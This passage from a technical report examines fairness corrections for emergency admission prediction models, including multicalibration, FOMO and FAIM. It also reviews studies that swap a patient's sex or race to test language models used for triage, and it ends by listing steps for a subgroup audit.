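3. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, the program shifts all of those scores by the difference. If Hispanic women in the 10% to 20% range have an average score of 14% but staff admitted 20% of them, each of their scores goes up by six points.
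4. The program checks everything again, because the shift also changed the averages for women and for Hispanic patients, and moved some scores into other ranges. It stops when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Shifting the scores of a share *s* of all patients by the difference *d* lowers the mean squared error by *s* × *d*². If the Hispanic women in the example were 2% of patients, the error would fall by 0.02 × 0.06², or 0.000072. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end after a limited number of shifts. Because each shift lowers the error, the correction can't reduce accuracy on the records used to make it, though it can on new patients.

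Ordinary recalibration applies one curve to everybody's scores, which can leave some groups worse off. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026), this kind of adjustment improved overall calibration but widened the calibration gaps between groups.

How much multicalibration protects patients depends on which groups it covers. A hospital that gives everyone in a group the group's average risk passes if the list of groups contains only the whole group, but fails if it also contains, say, the members with low blood pressure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted the list to include every sizeable group that a program could easily pick out from the data. Their first rough bound on the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra records. But it also grows with the sixth power of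 both 1/tolerance and 1/(share of patients in the smallest group), so tight tolerances and tiny groups require many more. They later improved on this bound.

Multicalibration was not designed to equalise miss rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance is above 50% will get wet on every rainy day in the drier city, although the forecast is unfair to neither city.

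Correcting a model changes its miss rate only if it moves patients' scores across the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, for example, a patient whose score rises from 14% to 20% still isn't flagged.

### Limiting the error as a percentage

The same error matters more for a group with a low base rate. In the Boston visits that Lett and colleagues studied, staff admitted 11% of Black women and 42% of White men, according to the study's supplement. Suppose a model's scores are five percentage points too high for both groups. A bed manager would plan 16 beds for every 100 Black women and need 11, and would plan 47 for every 100 White men and need 42. She might reasonably learn to ignore Black women's scores, even though an auditor would measure the same error in both groups.

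La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, proposed limiting the error as a percentage of the observed rate instead. An error of 5 percentage points is half of an observed rate of 10% but an eighth of a rate of 40%. With a tolerance of 10%, their method, *proportional multicalibration*, allows an error of 1 percentage point in the first case and 4 in the second.

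La Cava and colleagues proved that meeting this standard also limits the ordinary multicalibration error and how much a score's meaning can differ between groups. They tested the method in simulations and on emergency admissions. In the admissions test, it kept several measures of calibration error low at once across intersectional groups (those defined by two or more traits), with almost no loss in classification performance.

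The percentage version needs more data where admissions are rare. Measuring an admission rate with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate takes about 900 patients when the rate is 10%, but only 150 when it is 40%. The percentage version is also strictest at low scores, which are usually well below the threshold, so it may make scores more trustworthy for bed planning without reducing the number of missed patients much.

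### Training to lower the highest miss rate

*Fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization* (FOMO) changes how the model is trained. Lett and colleagues used it to aim for both high balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and the lowest possible miss rate in the group where that rate was highest.

The program gives each training patient a weight that depends on traits such as race and sex. An error on a patient with weight two counts twice as much as an error on a patient with weight one. The program trains a model with these weights and measures how well the model meets both goals. It then keeps the most successful sets of weights, varies them and trains again. After many rounds, it has a collection of models in which any model that does better than another on one goal does worse on the other.

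A formula then picks one model from the collection, based on how far each is from the worst result on each goal. A hospital could pick a different one, depending on how much overall accuracy it is willing to give up to miss fewer patients in the worst-served group, which is a value judgement.

### What the Boston study found

Correcting a model for race and sex separately can leave disparities between groups defined by both. In an invented example, a model misses 20% of admitted patients of each race and each sex, but misses three times as many Black women as Black men.

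| Missed admissions | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

To find out how often this matters in practice, Lett and colleagues used 160,016 adult visits from the Boston database and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital between June and August 2019. In each dataset, they compared uncorrected models with models corrected for a single trait, for each trait separately ("marginal" correction), or for combinations of traits ("intersectional" correction). The adult data had ten combined groups, from five racial and ethnic categories and two genders. The children's data recorded race and ethnicity as separate traits.

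Each comparison used 100 trials, with the visits split at random into one half for training and one for testing. The table shows the average across the combined groups. The changes in calibration error come from multicalibration, and the changes in miss rates come from FOMO.

| | No correction | Each trait separately | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
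| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Miss rate, adults | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Miss rate, children | 0.108 | — | 0.102 |

Correction hardly changed overall performance. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models', at about 0.85 for adults and 0.88 for children. The clearest loss was in the children's models that FOMO trained on combined groups, where the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64. These models lost precision at very high thresholds, but their precision was nearly unchanged at thresholds that caught more than half of the admissions. The loss would therefore mainly affect a hospital that acts only on the most certain predictions.

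The calibration results are less impressive than they look when given as percentages. Lett and colleagues set a tolerance of one percentage point, but the average error in the test data was still 6.5 points for adults and 8.9 points for Black women, whose admission rate was 11%. The error for Black women may be partly because the method skips any combination of group and score range that contains less than 0.1% of patients, and few Black women would have had high scores. A shortage of Black women overall can't fully explain it, because they made 27,486 of the visits.

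A tighter tolerance doesn't necessarily work better. When Lett and colleagues made it very strict, some models fitted chance patterns in the training data and did worse on new visits. The program corrected nothing when the tolerance was very loose.

### How many patients the correction would catch

Out of every 1,000 admissions in the average adult group, correcting for each trait separately caught 10 patients whom the uncorrected model missed, and correcting for combined groups caught another 7.

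These averages give every group the same weight, so American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made 170 visits, count as much as White women, who made 50,174. The figures for individual groups show more clearly what a hospital would gain by correcting for combined groups instead of for each trait separately.

| Group | Missed per 1,000 admissions, each trait separately | Missed per 1,000 admissions, combined groups | Extra patients caught in the full data |
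|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native men | 218 | 206 | 1 |
| Asian men | 205 | 192 | 13 |
| Asian women | 150 | 144 | 6 |
| White women | 161 | 153 | 145 |

The table lists the four adult groups for which Lett and colleagues report a significant further reduction. The last column is each group's improvement multiplied by its admissions. The total is about 165 patients, nearly all of them White women, out of 47,283 admissions over nine years. The four groups do not include Black or Hispanic patients, although the evidence that this hospital admitted too few patients is strongest for them.

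The gaps between groups also remained wide. After the correction, the model missed 206 of every 1,000 admissions among American Indian or Alaska Native men, compared with 144 among Asian women.

The low P values are little evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere, because all 100 trials reshuffled the same visits. The tests mostly show that the improvement was consistent across reshuffles. For the smallest group, the test half of the data would contain about 41 admissions, and the improvement amounts to half a patient.

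The researchers also trained the adult FOMO models on only about 16,000 visits, a tenth of the total, to save computing time. That would include about 17 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native men. More training data might have produced a larger gain, or left less for the correction to fix.

It is also unclear how much better FOMO is than lowering the threshold for everyone. The corrected models ranked patients about as well as the original ones, so missing fewer patients overall would mean raising more false alarms. As a rough guide, if the scores of admitted and discharged patients followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.85, lowering the threshold until misses fell from 142 to 125 per 1,000 admissions would add about 70 false alarms among the roughly 2,400 patients sent home over the same period. A fair test would set the original and corrected models to flag the same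 number of patients and compare whom they missed.

The choice of inputs can affect the miss rate much more than correcting the model does. Adding race to Licoppe and colleagues' admission model raised the miss rate for Black patients by six times as much as FOMO lowered it for the average adult group.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many sets of weights can give a model almost the same accuracy, so Liu and colleagues looked for the fairest among them, using a method called fairness-aware interpretable modeling (FAIM). They started with an ordinary logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input, and randomly varied the weights. They kept the models that ranked patients nearly as well as the original and scored each on how much its error rates differed between groups defined by race and sex.

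FAIM shows the ranked models in an interactive display so clinicians can reject any that make no medical sense. In Boston, the top model left out both race and sex and gave less weight to patients' pain scores. In Singapore, the top model left out race but kept sex, partly because Liu and colleagues knew of no evidence of sex bias in hospital admissions there.

The study compared FAIM with several older corrections. *Reweighing* changes how much each training record counts. *Reductions* train a model while limiting how much error rates can differ between groups. *Equalized-odds post-processing* randomly changes some patients' flags after training. In the table, "gap" is the difference between the highest and lowest group sensitivity, in percentage points, and "missed" is the number of missed patients per 1,000 admissions.

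| Method | Gap, Boston | Missed, Boston | Gap, Singapore | Missed, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 32 | 285 | 30 | 287 |
| Race and sex left out | 16 | 293 | 25 | 280 |
| FAIM | 13 | 275 | 23 | 281 |
| Reweighing | 21 | 291 | 24 | 288 |
| Reductions | 4 | 343 | 4 | 458 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 73 | 665 | 69 | 673 |

FAIM made missed admissions more even between groups but did little to reduce their total number. In Boston, it missed 10 fewer patients per 1,000 admissions than the ordinary model and raised 13 more false alarms per 1,000 patients who were not admitted. It reduced the gap between groups there by more than half, while its AUROC fell only from 0.790 to 0.786. But just leaving out race and sex achieved 86% of that reduction, and 72% of the smaller reduction in Singapore.

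The reductions method nearly eliminated the gap, but the corrected models missed 58 more patients per 1,000 admissions in Boston and 171 more in Singapore. This looks like levelling down, at least in part, because overall sensitivity fell as the groups became more equal. Equalized-odds post-processing did so badly, even on the gap it is designed to close, that the set-up seems more likely to be at fault than the method.

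Liu and colleagues overstate how much the reductions method worsens prediction in Boston. They report that AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71 there, but their version of the method gives only yes-or-no flags, and the AUROC of such flags is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the ordinary model at its own threshold, that average is 0.72. The like-for-like loss was therefore between one and two points in Boston, though it was about seven points in Singapore.

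In 2026, Shin and colleagues compared a correction to the data (reweighting), one to the model (a reductions method) and one to its scores (multicalibration). They used 126,819 visits from the Boston database and measurements from the first two hours after arrival. Reweighting cut the age gap in error rates by 81% in a random forest and 86% in a logistic regression, but it made the models worse at ranking patients. The reductions method largely preserved the models' ability to rank patients. Multicalibration reduced calibration gaps by sex and age, but didn't consistently reduce the gaps in error rates.

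That last result is what the theory predicts, so a hospital shouldn't expect a multicalibrated model to miss fewer patients. The large reduction for age isn't clearly an improvement, because admission rates differ so much by age that equalizing the error rates can mean missing more older patients or raising many false alarms for younger ones.

Shin's team and Liu's team also disagree about which methods worsen a model's ranking of patients. Liu's team found almost no loss from reweighing and a large loss from reductions. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Liu's team calculated the AUROC of yes-or-no flags. A developer would have to test the corrections on the hospital's own model before choosing one.

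*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, 2020) found that penalising differences between groups during training made clinical risk models perform worse and created new differences in calibration between groups. FAIM avoids some of these problems by considering only models that rank patients almost as well as the original, but this also limits how much it can reduce differences between groups.

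### Correcting toward a biased label

All of these methods measure success against the recorded outcome. If staff admitted too few patients from a group, fitting the model more closely to their decisions could make it reproduce that under-admission more closely. Multicalibration does have this problem in some cases, depending on the model's scores before correction.

Suppose that half of a group of similar patients need a bed but staff admit only 40% of the group. If the model gives them a score of 46%, multicalibration lowers it to 40%, further from the 50% who need a bed. With a threshold of 45%, the correction would remove the flag from all of them. If the original score was 34%, multicalibration raises it to 40%, which is still too low but closer. In this example, the correction increases the score's error whenever the original score is between 40% and 60%, and reduces it otherwise.

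Multicalibrating a race-blind admission model by race would probably make it miss more Black patients. Licoppe and colleagues' race-blind model gave Black patients higher scores, on average, than the race-aware version did. Multicalibration would lower those scores towards the recorded admission rate, much as adding race did. Lett and colleagues' models already had race as an input, so the correction had less of this gap to close, but it still adjusted scores towards the recorded admission rates. Coggan and colleagues' matched comparisons suggest that those rates may be too low for Black and Hispanic patients.

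This objection applies less to FOMO, because FOMO lowers a group's miss rate by flagging more of its patients. Some of the extra flags would presumably go to patients whom staff wrongly sent home, since those patients resemble the ones staff admitted. But the program counts those flags as false alarms, so it tends to add fewer of them. It also concentrates on the group with the highest recorded miss rate, so it can leave out a group whose true miss rate is higher because staff wrongly sent some of its patients home.

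Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent unfairness that arises while a model learns from data, and did not address bias already in the data. Pfohl likewise warned that fairness methods of this kind can't detect or fix errors in how the outcome was measured.

The same model can have both kinds of unfairness, so the objection doesn't rule out correction altogether. If a model's scores for a group are below even that group's recorded admission rate, raising them helps whether or not staff admitted too few of its patients. Lowering a group's scores is much riskier when there is evidence that staff admitted too few. A developer could delay lowering them until someone has checked the group against another outcome, such as critical treatment. The model would be less well calibrated to admissions, but keeping flags on patients who may need them matters more.

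### Other hospitals, later years and actual care

Lett and colleagues trained and tested each model on random halves of the same hospital's visits, so they didn't test whether a correction made at one hospital works at another. Each shift depends on how far the model's scores were from that hospital's admission rate. If a second hospital admits Black women at a higher rate than the first, a shift that improved their scores at the first could make them worse at the second.

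Random halves also mix earlier and later visits, so the study doesn't show how long a correction lasts. The children's data come from a single summer, when the respiratory viruses that fill children's wards in winter are mostly absent. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a model on 77,481 visits from a later period, and the model ranked patients about equally well in both sexes and on either side of age 65. But the developers recalibrated its scores for everyone together, so the test doesn't show whether a correction for particular groups would last. Boston Children's Hospital has funding to develop methods that monitor and correct admission models continuously, according to FindATrial's *Keeping ER admission prediction tools accurate and fair*.

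Lett and colleagues corrected for race, ethnicity and gender, but not for insurance or age. Age may be the more serious omission, because the Dutch admission model's miss rates differed widely by age. The Boston models used age as an input, but that doesn't prevent miss rates from differing by age. Correcting for insurance would be harder, because multicalibration requires the number of patients with each type of insurance who went home, which the adult database doesn't record.

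Nobody has shown that a corrected admission model changes the care patients receive, and even an accurate score may not change it. ReachMD describes a randomised trial in one emergency department in which a risk score predicted deaths better than physicians did. Admissions, intensive care admissions and length of stay were similar whether or not physicians saw the score. The trial was too small to detect most clinical effects, and a gain of 17 patients per 1,000 admissions would be even harder to detect.

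Hospitals also rarely publish the figures that would show whether a tool needs correcting. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review of tools in use, found only one study that reported ranking and calibration for separate groups as the review recommends.

Boston Children's Hospital is planning a more direct test, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition*. Emergency physicians will predict whether a patient will be admitted, see a recommendation from either the original model or one corrected for calibration errors in subgroups, and predict again. According to the registry copy at Syfrah (2024), the trial is due to start in January 2027 and aims to enroll ten physicians.

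The physicians will assess only patients they aren't treating, so the trial can measure whether the corrected model changes their predictions but not whether it changes care. Ten physicians are also probably too few to show whether they follow the model's advice equally for different groups. The trial checks their predictions against what happened to each patient, so a physician who correctly says that a patient needs a bed will be marked wrong if staff sent that patient home.

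## Whether language models triage the same patient differently by sex or race

All the corrections described so far need a recorded outcome as a target, and that outcome may itself reflect unfair decisions by staff. Fairness can also be defined without one, as giving the same answer to two patients who differ only in a trait with no clinical bearing. Kusner and colleagues named this *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. Researchers can check for it without knowing the right answer by using a counterfactual test, or swap test, like those on the Fort Worth waiting-time model.

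Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, suit this test well. They work with ordinary text, so a researcher can easily edit a patient's description. Their training on an enormous amount of human writing may also have given them associations with names or phrases that no developer intended. And unlike a nurse, a model can triage the same patient twice with no memory of the first time.

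### Rewriting a case

The simplest method is to fill in a template. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built short cases from the Boston emergency records. One describes Keisha, a 59-year-old female with abdominal pain and fast breathing, and lists her vital signs, pain score and medications. A second case is identical except that the patient is a male named DeShawn. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names common among people of the patient's race and sex.

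Real notes are harder to rewrite, especially in French, where adjectives and participles also show a person's gender. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to rewrite notes from Bordeaux and Boston. Two members of the team checked 750 of the rewritten notes, disagreed about eight and classed none as a failure.

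### Consistent changes and random ones

Young and Matthews gave 9,346 such pairs to five models and asked for an ESI level. Each model saw every case with four different prompts:

- a plain request for a triage level
- a request to reason step by step first
- an instruction to ignore the patient's demographics
- the plain request, with the patient's name, age and sex removed from the case

With the plain request, swapping the patient's gender and name changed the triage level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these changes would have happened without a swap, because language models can give different answers to the same text even on the most repeatable setting, which the researchers used.

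The researchers directly measured random variation in triage level for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash. They ran 500 cases through it twice, and the level changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). For the other four models, the fourth prompt gives a rough substitute. It removes the name, age and sex, which makes the two versions of each case identical, so any difference between the two answers must be random.

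The table compares the two rates. Its last three columns are calculated from the published rates and ratios and cover only the plain request. "Difference" is how much more often the model rated the woman as less urgent than the man, in percentage points.

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed on identical text | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 |
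| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews treated any rate above 5% as evidence that a model is sensitive to gender, and concluded that all five are. That seems wrong for at least Mistral and Nemotron, which changed their answers more often on identical text than after a gender swap, so their swap rates are weak evidence about gender. The identical-text rates aren't an exact measure of randomness, because a case without an age may leave a model less certain.

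The difference between the number of changes toward more urgent and toward less urgent is a better measure of bias, because random changes should cancel out. DeepSeek changed about as many answers on identical text as it did after a swap, but about two thirds of the changes after a swap rated the woman less urgent, while the changes on identical text split evenly. Almost none of Gemini's changes were random, but they went in both directions, leaving a difference of only 1.7 points. The differences for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

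A swap also changes the patient's name, which can change the triage level even when the gender stays the same. When the researchers gave DeepSeek a different name of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah instead of Keisha, 9.9% of levels changed, evenly in both directions. When they changed only the gender, 11.0% changed, and the woman was rated less urgent in about three in five of those changes. Stated gender therefore seems to affect DeepSeek's ratings more than the name does.

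The same experiment is hard to interpret for Gemini. Changing only the gender, changing only the name, and removing both while keeping the age each altered 18% to 19% of its answers, more than changing gender and name together did. The researchers ran these three tests through a different online service from the main one. If the two services run the model slightly differently, that alone could explain why the three rates are so similar.

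Young and Matthews also conclude that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, but the ratios they compare don't show this. The ratio of changes against women to changes against men was 1.25 when they removed name and gender but kept age, and 1.00 when they removed age too. The first ratio comes from comparing the edited case with the original. The second comes from comparing two identical edited cases, so 1.00 is the expected result whatever effect age has.

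#### Asking the model to be fair

An instruction to ignore demographics reduced bias in one model and increased it in another. Gemini's difference fell from 1.7 points to about 0.6, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-4.1-Nano, which had been close to even, changed its answer in 38% of pairs and rated the man as less urgent about 4 points more often than the woman. A hospital that added such an instruction without testing it could introduce a bias.

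Results were worse when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Four of the models changed their answers in 47% to 64% of pairs, and Gemini put 93% of all patients in level 1. Part of this may be due to errors in how the researchers read answers from the replies. The prompt asked for the triage level at the end of the reply, and the researchers limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Long replies could have been cut off before the answer, yet the researchers counted only five of some 374,000 replies as unreadable. Until someone checks for this problem, the result is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning.

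### Sex and race together

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning mostly reduced bias. They started from a public sample of 205 Boston patients, dropped those with little data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven models then triaged the 2,280 versions.

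With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the widest gap, giving Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full level, although it is two thirds of one. With step-by-step reasoning, the effect of sex disappeared in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet but remained in Claude 3 Haiku. An effect of race remained in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The paper's text describes more bias than its figures support. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined, but the text reports significant bias in every model. White men came last in three of the seven models, including one tie, but the text reports that they came last in all seven.

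The published averages also suggest that some results come from very few patients. The averages for Llama 3.1, Gemini and o3-mini are consistent with a sample of 190. Those for GPT-4o are all multiples of 1/44, and those for GPT-4o-mini are all multiples of 1/65, as they would be if these two models had given usable answers for only 44 and 65 patients. The averages for the two Claude models are consistent with samples of 60 and 42. The widest gaps are all in the four models with these smaller apparent samples.

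Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of traits in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, then added one of 23 labels to each, such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income, and kept one version with no label. Nine other models rated how urgent the case was, recommended tests and treatment, and indicated whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

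The labels affected triage less than any other decision. They changed urgency ratings significantly in only two of the nine models, by about 3%. Llama 3.1 rated Black and Native American patients as more urgent, and Gemma 2 did the same for homeless patients. The effect on mental health assessments was far larger. GPT-4o recommended these assessments for homeless patients 73% more often than for the same patients without a label.

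The final version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, said in its press release *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models also recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients as "much more likely" to be sent for urgent care. Judging by the 2024 results, "much more likely" describes the differences in mental health recommendations better than those in triage. UCSF adds that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for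 GPT-4o.

In both studies, when a model treated Black patients differently, it usually rated them as more urgent, whereas nurses at Kaiser tended to underrate Black patients' urgency. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models' higher ratings are a side effect of safety training. Moving one group up the queue harms other patients by making them wait longer.

In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, an earlier version of their paper, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) considered it reasonable to hide sex and race from a triage model. In the 2026 version, they warn that this isn't enough, because such details are sometimes clinically useful.

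### Cues other than stated sex or race

Hiding a patient's race also doesn't remove details associated with it. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such details on GPT-4o-mini, using 220 Boston visits. For each detail, Zhang added a favourable or an unfavourable sentence before the case. The insurance sentence said the patient either had "comprehensive private insurance coverage" or was uninsured and had put off care because of the cost.

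For about three quarters of the 32 details, the two sentences led to significantly different average triage levels. Some details moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not, so the level may have depended on the topic mentioned rather than on whether the mention was favourable.

Zhang's best example is arrival by ambulance, which GPT-4o-mini treated as a sign of severity. In the full Boston records, White patients arrived by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same triage level. A model that isn't given a patient's race could therefore still rate White patients as more urgent on average.

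But many of the sentences would matter to a good nurse. One patient left hospital within the past two weeks, another is afraid of a violent partner, and the uninsured patient has delayed care and may be sicker as a result. Arriving by ambulance is also a fair sign of severity, and conventional models use it. Zhang intended the details to have no bearing on the ESI level. That is plausible for some of them, such as neighbourhood air quality or whether the buses were running, and the test would be more convincing if it had used only details like these.

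### A model trained to imitate nurses

Guerra-Adames and colleagues instead used the swap test to look for bias in nurses' past decisions. They trained a language model, Mistral NeMo, on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital until it agreed with the nurses' triage levels about as well as triage staff in published studies agree with each other. They then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 other records. If the model assigns a different level when the sex is swapped, it may have learned this from the nurses.

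The swap changed the level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux records, and the female version was rated less urgent 1.1 percentage points more often than the male version. In the Boston records, the figures were 28.2% and 2.2 points. These differences use the same scale as the last column of the EQUITRIAGE table, so DeepSeek's bias was about twice that of the imitation of Boston's nurses, and Gemini's was slightly smaller. Young and Matthews compare their results with an earlier version's figure of 2.1% for Bordeaux, which apparently came from adding the results for the two directions of the swap (0.8 and 1.3) instead of averaging them.

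An average shift of 0.011 of a triage level is negligible for an individual patient. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a 1.1-point difference would mean about 110,000 ratings of lower urgency for women in France each year, but they caution against giving this number much weight because it is a count of a model's predictions, not of patients.

It is also unclear whether the nurses were biased, because the model could have learned to rate men as more urgent from nurses who treated everyone by the same rule. Suppose that nurses move pale, sweating patients up a level without writing down why, and that among patients with identical records, 12% of the men and 10% of the women look like that. The model has only the records, so it learns that a man with this record is slightly more likely to get an urgent level. The researchers argue that the swap rules out men being sicker as the explanation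 because it keeps the clinical content fixed, but this overlooks how the model learned from the nurses' decisions.

The model was also given the nurse's sex, and the difference between male and female versions appeared only where the nurse was a woman. This counts against the explanation, because hidden differences between patients should affect male and female nurses' decisions alike, unless the two write their notes differently or see different patients. However, male nurses handled less than a quarter of the records, so the results for them are less precise.

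The researchers also retrained the model on Boston records with every reference to sex removed. The average gap between men's and women's predicted levels disappeared, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. This is encouraging for developers who want to train a triage model on nurses' decisions, but it doesn't prove that the gap was unjustified.

### When a different answer is correct

Sex is often clinically relevant, so some changes in triage level after swapping a patient's sex are correct. Zhang's instructions to GPT-4o-mini, for example, list a possible ectopic pregnancy as a reason for level 2. A model that follows them should rate some young women with abdominal pain as more urgent than men with the same record, but a swap test would count this as bias. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and 22 other cases, such as testicular complaints, but kept ordinary abdominal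 pain.

The results for chest pain are the hardest to interpret. When DeepSeek rated a man and a woman with chest pain differently, it rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man as less urgent 10 times, by far its most lopsided result. Rating a middle-aged man as more urgent could reflect a real difference in risk, because men tend to have heart attacks at younger ages than women. But DeepSeek could equally have learned this from a long history of doctors taking women's chest pain less seriously.

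Across all complaints, Gemini's changes were about evenly split for patients under 45 but went against women by more than two to one from age 65. If differences in heart risk explained the gap, it should shrink in old age, when women's risk catches up with men's, so Gemini's pattern looks more like an error. DeepSeek's bias was greatest between 45 and 64, which fits either explanation.

Race suits the test better than sex because the ESI has no rule that depends on race, and a patient's stated race rarely adds information about urgency beyond the complaint and vital signs.

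### Artificial cases

The cases in EQUITRIAGE are a few lines long and leave out how the patient looks, walks, breathes and speaks. Young and Matthews suggest that the bias they measured is therefore a minimum. The bias could also be smaller with a full set of notes, because a model with little clinical information has more reason to rely on age and sex, and the added detail might reduce their influence. The sample is also atypical, since nurses had put 16.8% of these patients in level 1, compared with 5.9% of eligible Boston visits.

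Editing can create records unlike any in the model's training data. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed the sex only in the written note, their model rated patients as more urgent on balance, whether the change was from male to female or from female to male. When they changed only the sex field, the model rated patients as less urgent, again in both directions. A preference for one sex can't produce the same shift in both directions, so the shifts probably came from something odd about the edited records.

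### Equal answers and unequal miss rates

A model can pass a swap test and still miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men. In an invented example, a model ignores sex and gives an urgent level only to patients who report pressure in the chest. If 80 of 100 men having a heart attack report pressure and 60 of 100 women do, the model misses 20% of the men and 40% of the women. It passes the test because swapping the sex in any of these records changes nothing. To miss fewer women, it might have to treat breathlessness and nausea as more alarming in a woman than in a man, and then it would fail the test.

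The race-aware breast cancer model that Kerlikowske and colleagues studied is an example of this conflict. It would fail a swap test by design, but it identified far more of the Black women who had advanced cancer.

A useless model can also pass a fairness test, for example by putting every patient in level 3. The models in EQUITRIAGE matched the nurse's level in only 35% to 44% of cases, and Gemini moved 78% of the patients nurses had put in level 1 down to level 2. Errors of that size would matter more to most patients than a difference of a point or two between the sexes.

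Young and Matthews compared their models' triage levels with what happened to the patients. At each level DeepSeek assigned, the shares of women and men the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They present this as proof that a model can be calibrated for both sexes and still fail a swap test. That is true in principle, but the calculation seems to include both the male and female versions of every case. If so, the "women" and the "men" are the same patients, and their admission rates could hardly differ.

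### Older models and real departments

Most of the models in these studies are no longer current. Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and o3-mini, and Zhang used GPT-4o-mini. Newer generations have replaced all of these. EQUITRIAGE tested Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3.1, which also have successors. The results varied so much between models, and even between prompts for the same model, that they are a poor guide to how a newer model would triage patients.

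The model versions researchers tested for bias may also differ from those a hospital would install. Lee and colleagues got the best triage from GPT-4o by showing it 40 similar past cases with the triage levels nurses had assigned. This cut undertriage on the Boston records from 32% to 14%. But they ran their bias test without these examples, and the examples could pass on any bias the nurses had.

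Lee and colleagues mention that hospitals have begun to adopt AI for triage, and their 2025 version gives Johns Hopkins as the example. The Johns Hopkins tool, TriageGO, is a random forest, not a language model. All the language-model tests described here used stored records or written cases, so none measured whether nurses would accept a model's advice more readily for some patients than for others. Omar's team planned to pilot models in hospitals next, according to Mount Sinai.

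## What a subgroup audit has to contain and what the law requires

Before a hospital relies on an admission or triage model, it needs a subgroup audit, which measures the model's errors separately for each group of the hospital's own patients. Results from Boston or Fort Worth can't replace this audit, because error rates depend on the local patients, the threshold and how staff respond to a flag. US law requires hospitals to look for discrimination in these tools but doesn't specify how.

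An auditor who has already seen the results can pick a label, a threshold or a set of groups that makes a gap disappear. It is therefore best to settle the first five of these steps in advance:

1. Write down what a flag makes staff do, such as starting to look for a bed, and what happens to a patient the model misses.
2. Choose a label, plus a second one that depends less on staff decisions, such as critical treatment.
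3. List the visits the model would score in practice, and count any that the audit leaves out.
4. Fix the threshold at the value staff will use.
5. Name the groups, including any combinations such as Black women or uninsured men.
6. Report each group's size, base rate, miss rate, false alarm rate, precision and calibration, with confidence intervals.
7. Repeat the audit once the tool is in use, and again whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes the threshold.

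Published studies often skip the fourth step. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness in adults and found an average AUROC of 0.874, but they also found incomplete reporting of calibration and of error rates at particular thresholds. A hospital needs those error rates because models with similar AUROCs can have very different miss rates, as the two Montreal hospitals' models did.

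### Which visits to count

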